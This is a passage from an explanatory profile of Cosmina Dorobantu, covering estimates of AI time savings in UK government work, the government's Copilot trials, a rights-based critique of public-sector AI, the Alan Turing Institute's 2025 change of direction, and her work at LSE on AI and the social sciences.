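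This method has several weaknesses, some of which Straub and colleagues acknowledge. They worked largely without the departments concerned, and they could not measure how much of the work was already automated. Many of the transaction counts date from 2017 or earlier. The score also comes from research on older kinds of computerisation. It measures how routine a task is, so a high score does not show that the task needs AI. The researchers assessed generative AI separately, for only 20 services with fewer routine tasks. They found medium potential in 14 and high potential in one.

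In her evidence, Dorobantu also described the billion as micro-transactions, the small steps within an application, whereas Straub and colleagues counted whole transactions, such as a new claim for a disability benefit, each made up of several tasks. The number of small steps must therefore be much higher than 120 million, though nobody has counted them. The study also left out local councils, the health service and the upkeep of existing claims, so it may well understate the opportunity across the public sector.

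The study's estimate of the gain is simple to reproduce. Saving one minute on each of 120 million transactions would save two million hours. A full-time employee works roughly 1,690 hours a year (about 36.4 hours a week for 46.5 weeks), so the saving is about 1,200 working years. This is useful but small, equal to about 0.24% of a civil service of 500,000. The one-minute saving is an assumption. If AI saved ten minutes each time, the gain would be 12,000 working years, and if staff had to spend the minute checking the software's work, there would be no gain.

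### What the government's trials found

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a later trial in which 20,000 government employees used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, for the last three months of 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. If this held all year, those employees would save nearly 1,200 working years, about as much as the estimated saving from cutting one minute from each of the 120 million transactions.

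Unlike that trial, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) had a comparison group. Its analysts surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without the tool, adjusted for differences such as job and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, or about 4% of working time. The users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and both groups estimated their own times.

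The least favourable result is in the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The evaluators asked staff to keep diaries and counted time spent on unused output as lost. Copilot saved a little time on most tasks, especially written ones, but added work to others, such as scheduling. The evaluators found no evidence that the savings had made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement.

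The trials make a one-minute saving look modest, but they do not test the 120 million directly. Staff used Copilot mainly to write emails, search for information and summarise meetings. The Department for Work and Pensions gave no licences to frontline Jobcentre staff, whose work is closer to what Straub and colleagues measured. The trials also used assistants from late 2024 and early 2025, which were much weaker than those of 2026. A better test would time the same passport or benefit applications with and without AI, and count the errors.

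### A rights-based objection

Mackenzie-Gray Scott's main concern is errors. In *AI and the Public Sector* (2026), a paper for the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, he argues that British public bodies are adopting AI with too little scrutiny, that people often cannot discover or challenge what a system has decided about them, and that the promised savings are doubtful. He cites the business department's trial in support. Officials may save time while citizens lose it, because the people harmed by a mistake have to find it and persuade someone to correct it.

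His paper challenges the idea that routine work is the natural place to start, though it is not a reply to Dorobantu. He sorts tasks by how much they vary and by whether an error could interfere with someone's human rights. Routine tasks are suitable for AI if errors cannot do such harm, but the others are a much harder case, and could include checking the documents in a benefit claim. Human oversight may not solve the problem, since reviewers tend to check a system less carefully the more reliable it is. Straub and colleagues measured only how much tasks vary, so their 120 million transactions include both kinds of routine work.

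Dorobantu's texts answer part of this. She and her co-authors opposed black boxes in high-stakes decisions, wanted AI to assist staff instead of replacing them, and asked government to follow its own ethics guidance. Like Mackenzie-Gray Scott, they thought government depended too heavily on large technology companies. Her advice to automate small steps also leaves an official in charge of the final decision, but a photo check that wrongly rejects someone's face can hold up a passport as much as a bad final decision can.

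The texts are weakest on what should happen after a mistake. None of the five recommendations of 2024 gives a wrongly refused applicant a way to appeal, or a regulator the power to switch a system off. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes an independent authority with enforcement powers, compulsory incident reports, and time-limited approvals for high-risk systems. Margetts has since moved closer to his concerns, saying in an interview with Pearson, in *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*, that AI systems are opaque and tend to spread accountability across many organisations. Dorobantu's strongest answer is her refusal to build a child protection system. Her reasons would apply equally to policing or benefit fraud, where the records also depend on whom officials chose to investigate.

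## Leaving the Turing and moving to the London School of Economics, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, two months after giving evidence to the parliamentary group, Dorobantu won the first AI and Robotics Research Community Award. According to LSE, it recognised her contribution to AI research in the UK and the collaborations she had fostered "between researchers, policymakers, and practitioners". That description fits the programme, which had depended from the start on matching officials with academics. The award's standing is hard to judge because LSE does not name the organisation that gives it and there were no earlier winners.

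By early September she had left the Turing, which was in the middle of a dispute about what a national AI institute should do.

### The Turing's change of direction

The dispute began with a plan by the Turing's managers to run fewer projects. The institute had spread its work across many fields, including health and environmental sustainability. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reported that staff were angry about the job cuts and scrapped research. Employees also alleged that Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding if it did not focus on defence, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025).

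In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the institute to ask for that focus and suggest an overhaul of its leadership. Claridge (2025) reported in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* that future government money would depend on the "delivery of the vision" in his letter. In August the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, received a whistleblowing complaint that accused the Turing's leaders of misusing public funds, creating a toxic working environment and failing in the charity's mission.

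The chief executive, Jean Innes, and the chair, Doug Gurr, told Kyle that the Turing would "step up" its work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities (those a country controls for itself). Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, saying that the reorganisation was nearly finished and it was time for a new leader. Kyle lost the science post in a reshuffle the same month, but the institute continued with the changes. By late October it had closed 78 projects, some of which had already finished, and launched a programme on defence, national security, health and the environment.

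The government argued mainly that the Turing relied heavily on public funding, including a £100 million grant in 2024, so it was fair for ministers to have a say in how it could give taxpayers value. A Turing spokesperson gave another reason, telling the technology news site The Stack that the institute should do science which "cannot or would not be undertaken by industry or individual universities".

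Critics accepted some defence work but objected to how much it would displace. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs the parliamentary group that had heard from Dorobantu in January, told Times Higher Education that focusing the Turing almost entirely on defence was "a perversion" of its original mission. He wanted a national body that could give dispassionate advice on the ethical use of AI. He also thought ministers were using the defence focus to cover for wider failures at the institute. Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, warned that a narrow focus could shut out many academics. Both men slightly understated what remained, since health and environmental research continued, but neither field covers advice to government.

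The government had a reasonable case for funding fewer projects, but a weaker one for dropping public policy. The Public Policy Programme had a good claim to stay by the spokesperson's test. Dorobantu said no other country had a national group like it, and a company that sells AI to government departments is badly placed to advise them on whether to buy it. Yet after Innes resigned, Turing leaders allegedly told staff that ministers had no interest in digital society and policy. If they did say this, it fits poorly with the government's plans to use AI in public services.

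### The departures and the Lords question

Margetts directed the programme until June 2025, according to Pearson, so her term ended before Kyle's July letter but after the Turing had begun to reorganise. Dorobantu's leaving date is not public. She had left by 3 September, when a member of the House of Lords asked the government what it thought of the programme's "potential closure". The member inferred this from the recent departure of both co-directors, and also asked how a closure would affect the Turing's charitable mission.

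The minister Lord Vallance replied on 19 September, and Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reproduces his answer. He said that a 2024 review had advised the Turing on its strategy and that the institute was now consulting on fewer projects. He added that the Turing was independent and was handling the consultation itself. He did not mention the programme, its directors or its possible closure.

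Dorobantu appears to have given no public reason for leaving. She may already have had a role at LSE by then. The *DSI Annual Report 2024/25* names her and Margetts as new senior advisers to LSE's Data Science Institute, a role she probably took up before her professorship. The order of events does not show whether she left because of the turmoil at the Turing, the offer from LSE or something else.

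It is also unclear what happened to the programme. The Turing does not seem to have announced that it was formally closing it, but public policy was not among the institute's priorities in October 2025, and some of the staff followed the founders to LSE. In March, LSE (2026) announced that the DSI had hired Florian Ostmann, the programme's head of AI governance, and Chris Thomas, who had led a Turing project on whether regulators were ready for AI. The programme once had more than 50 researchers, so with these two hires LSE gained some of its leadership and expertise but did not take it over.

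### Why AI needs social science

LSE announced Dorobantu's appointment as Professor in Practice on 16 September 2025, three days before Vallance's answer. Her main task was to help turn the DSI into a larger Global Institute for Technology and Society. The DSI already organised research and events on data science across the university, helped by a £3.7 million gift in 2022 from Stuart Roden, a former economics student, and his family.

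Two weeks later, she and Margetts published the intellectual case for the new institute in *Why AI needs social science* (2025). They argued that social science should shape AI alongside computer science, because humans are at the centre of AI and social science is the study of humans and the systems they organise themselves into. They also argued that AI could transform social science, much as it has the natural sciences.

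The two professors took the same case to a public event at LSE on 24 November, with the environmental economist Marion Dumas on the panel and LSE's president, Larry Kramer, in the chair. LSE's *AI, technology and society* (2025), the event page, starts from two facts. Developers train the most advanced models on trillions of tokens (fragments of text) that record how people communicate and behave, and the finished models then change how people work, learn and deal with one another. The page gives social scientists three jobs:

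1. Use what they know about people to improve the design of AI.
2. Study the most important effects of AI on economies and societies.
3. Use AI to do social science in new ways.

The case for the first job is incomplete. Language models learned to write fluently with little help from social theory, so the fact that they learn from human text does not by itself mean that their designers need a sociologist. Social science is more clearly useful once AI systems deal with people and with each other, because their designers then have to think about incentives. Dorobantu's study of an advertising exchange, which predates the current models, is a good example. Finer targeting on the exchange lowered prices yet raised revenue growth, and predicting that result takes some economics as well as good software.

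The second job is easier to justify, because a test of a model's abilities cannot show whether pupils who use it learn more, or whether employers respond to it by hiring fewer graduates. On LSE's fundraising page *Frontier technologies*, Dorobantu's examples of questions that will need social scientists are about education and labour markets.

On the third, LSE suggests that AI trained on its 130 years of knowledge and data could make discoveries. The comparison with natural science is optimistic. A laboratory can often check a predicted molecule within weeks, but nobody can rerun a country's economy with a different tax rate, so the causal questions in Dorobantu's 2022 article with MacArthur and Margetts are much harder to settle. AI can still save social scientists a lot of work, for example by sorting a century of parliamentary speeches by topic.

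Kramer has put the case more strongly than Dorobantu and Margetts, who make the more defensible argument that computer science is not enough. "All of the important issues and challenges around AI are social science problems," he said in The Korea Times' *LSE says global challenges in AI era demand stronger social sciences* (2026). This goes too far, because making a powerful model reliably do what its developers intend is a technical problem as well as a social one. As the head of a social science university, Kramer also has an obvious interest in the claim.

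### Workshops in Mexico City and Brasília

Some of her work at LSE continues what the Turing team did for British officials. In March 2026 she joined two sets of workshops on AI governance, run with the UK Foreign Office and led, according to LSE (2026), by Ostmann and Thomas. The two had run a similar programme in Manila in February, apparently without her, on bills then before the Philippine Congress.

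The Mexican Senate hosted the first set in Mexico City. Members of the legislature and the executive attended, along with Colombian experts who had advised their own government on AI. The second set, at the British Embassy in Brasília, drew participants from Brazil, Argentina and Chile, including staff of Brazil's data protection authority, which expected to become the country's main AI regulator under a proposed law. After opening lectures, participants compared the problems they faced and looked for ways to work together.

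Each set included a session on AI and the future of work, and the LSE team used these discussions to prepare for a September conference on the subject. LSE reports no effect on legislation in any of the countries, though a few days of workshops would be unlikely to have one so soon.

### The Global Forum and AI's effect on jobs

That conference was the first Global Forum on AI and the Social Sciences, the largest project Dorobantu has led at LSE. In February, LSE (2026) announced a $2 million grant for the Forum from the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, and named her and Margetts as the Forum's leaders. It is to meet every year on a different theme. Dorobantu called it "a cornerstone" of the planned institute and said she wanted its discussions to lead to "concrete commitments and action".

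The first meeting, on AI and labour markets, took place at LSE on 16 and 17 September 2026. According to LSE's *About the Global Forum 2026*, the university organised it with the International Labour Organization (the UN agency for work), and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) took part. Attendance was by invitation, but LSE streamed key parts online.

The first day covered the number and quality of jobs, including short talks on South Africa, China, India and South Korea. The second covered what governments could do, and LSE's programme, *Global Forum 2026*, lists skills policy, welfare, regulation, taxation and monetary policy among the options. Trade unionists had their own session, and speakers from Spain, South Korea and Chile described how their governments were building the expertise to respond. This last subject is close to Dorobantu's long-standing complaint that governments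 lack specialists.

LSE had planned three evidence reviews to accompany the meeting, on the number of jobs, their quality and the policy options. LSE's *Global Forum for AI and the Social Sciences* lists two published reports. *AI's Quantitative Impacts on Labour Markets* has six authors, with Dorobantu listed first. *AI's Impacts on the Quality of Work* has seven, with Thomas first and Dorobantu second. Margetts co-wrote both.

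The quantitative question is difficult for two reasons. First, researchers often begin with exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do. Like the Turing study's score for routine government work, exposure doesn't show what employers will do. Second, lower costs can increase demand. If AI halves the cost of translating a contract, firms may have many more contracts translated, so the number of translators could fall or rise.

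The other difficulty is to separate AI from everything else that affects hiring. One common method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in an exposed occupation with the change in a similar but less exposed one:

estimated effect = change in exposed jobs − change in comparison jobs

Suppose that employment in customer service falls from 100,000 to 90,000 over two years, while in a comparable occupation that hardly uses AI it falls from 100,000 to 96,000. The estimated effect is −10,000 − (−4,000) = −6,000, or 6,000 jobs lost to AI. This estimate is correct only if employment in the two occupations would have changed by the same amount without AI. It leaves out any jobs that AI creates elsewhere, and it overstates the loss if some displaced staff move into the comparison occupation, because their arrival reduces the decline there. In 2022, Dorobantu and her co-authors wanted governments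 to ask causal questions of this kind, which suit her training as an economist better than much of her earlier work on AI did.

LSE also wanted the Forum to lead to action, and planned a Commitment Charter in which policymakers, funders, companies and researchers would pledge to work together. On the opening day, 15 participating organisations announced research projects, datasets, collaborations and funding, according to LSE's *Latest news from the Data Science Institute*. It is too early to tell how many of these promises the organisations will keep.

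On the same day, LSE announced $1.5 million from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, for research on AI and the economy. The announcement does not specify Dorobantu's part in the grant. In 2024 she, Margetts and Bright asked government to find new research partners who could offer independent advice, partly because it relied too heavily on technology companies. A university can still do honest research on AI's economic effects with money from one of those companies, but it will have to show that the company has no influence over the questions or the results.

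### Co-director of the DSI

Margetts moved to LSE full-time in the summer of 2026. On 22 June, LSE (2026) announced that she would be a professor in its Department of Government and director of the DSI, and that Dorobantu would become co-director. This was much the same arrangement as they had had at the Turing. In that announcement, LSE credited Margetts with founding and directing the Turing programme and did not mention Dorobantu's part in it, but it called them co-founders when it announced Dorobantu's own appointment.

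Co-director is her newest title. She is also a senior adviser at the International Growth Centre, whose profile lists her as Professor in Practice, so she may be both co-director and Professor in Practice at LSE. The DSI arranged to host a conference with the centre and the World Bank in 2026, though LSE does not say whether she was involved. She was still a Turing OII Fellow at Oxford in November 2025.

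The Global Institute did not yet exist in the autumn of 2026, and after the September Forum LSE was still looking for founding partners to pay for it. Its name was also unsettled. LSE used both "Technology and Society" and "Frontier Technologies and Society", and The Korea Times used "Future Technologies and Society" in August. The DSI was handing its undergraduate courses to another department from the 2026/27 academic year, which should leave its staff more time for research.
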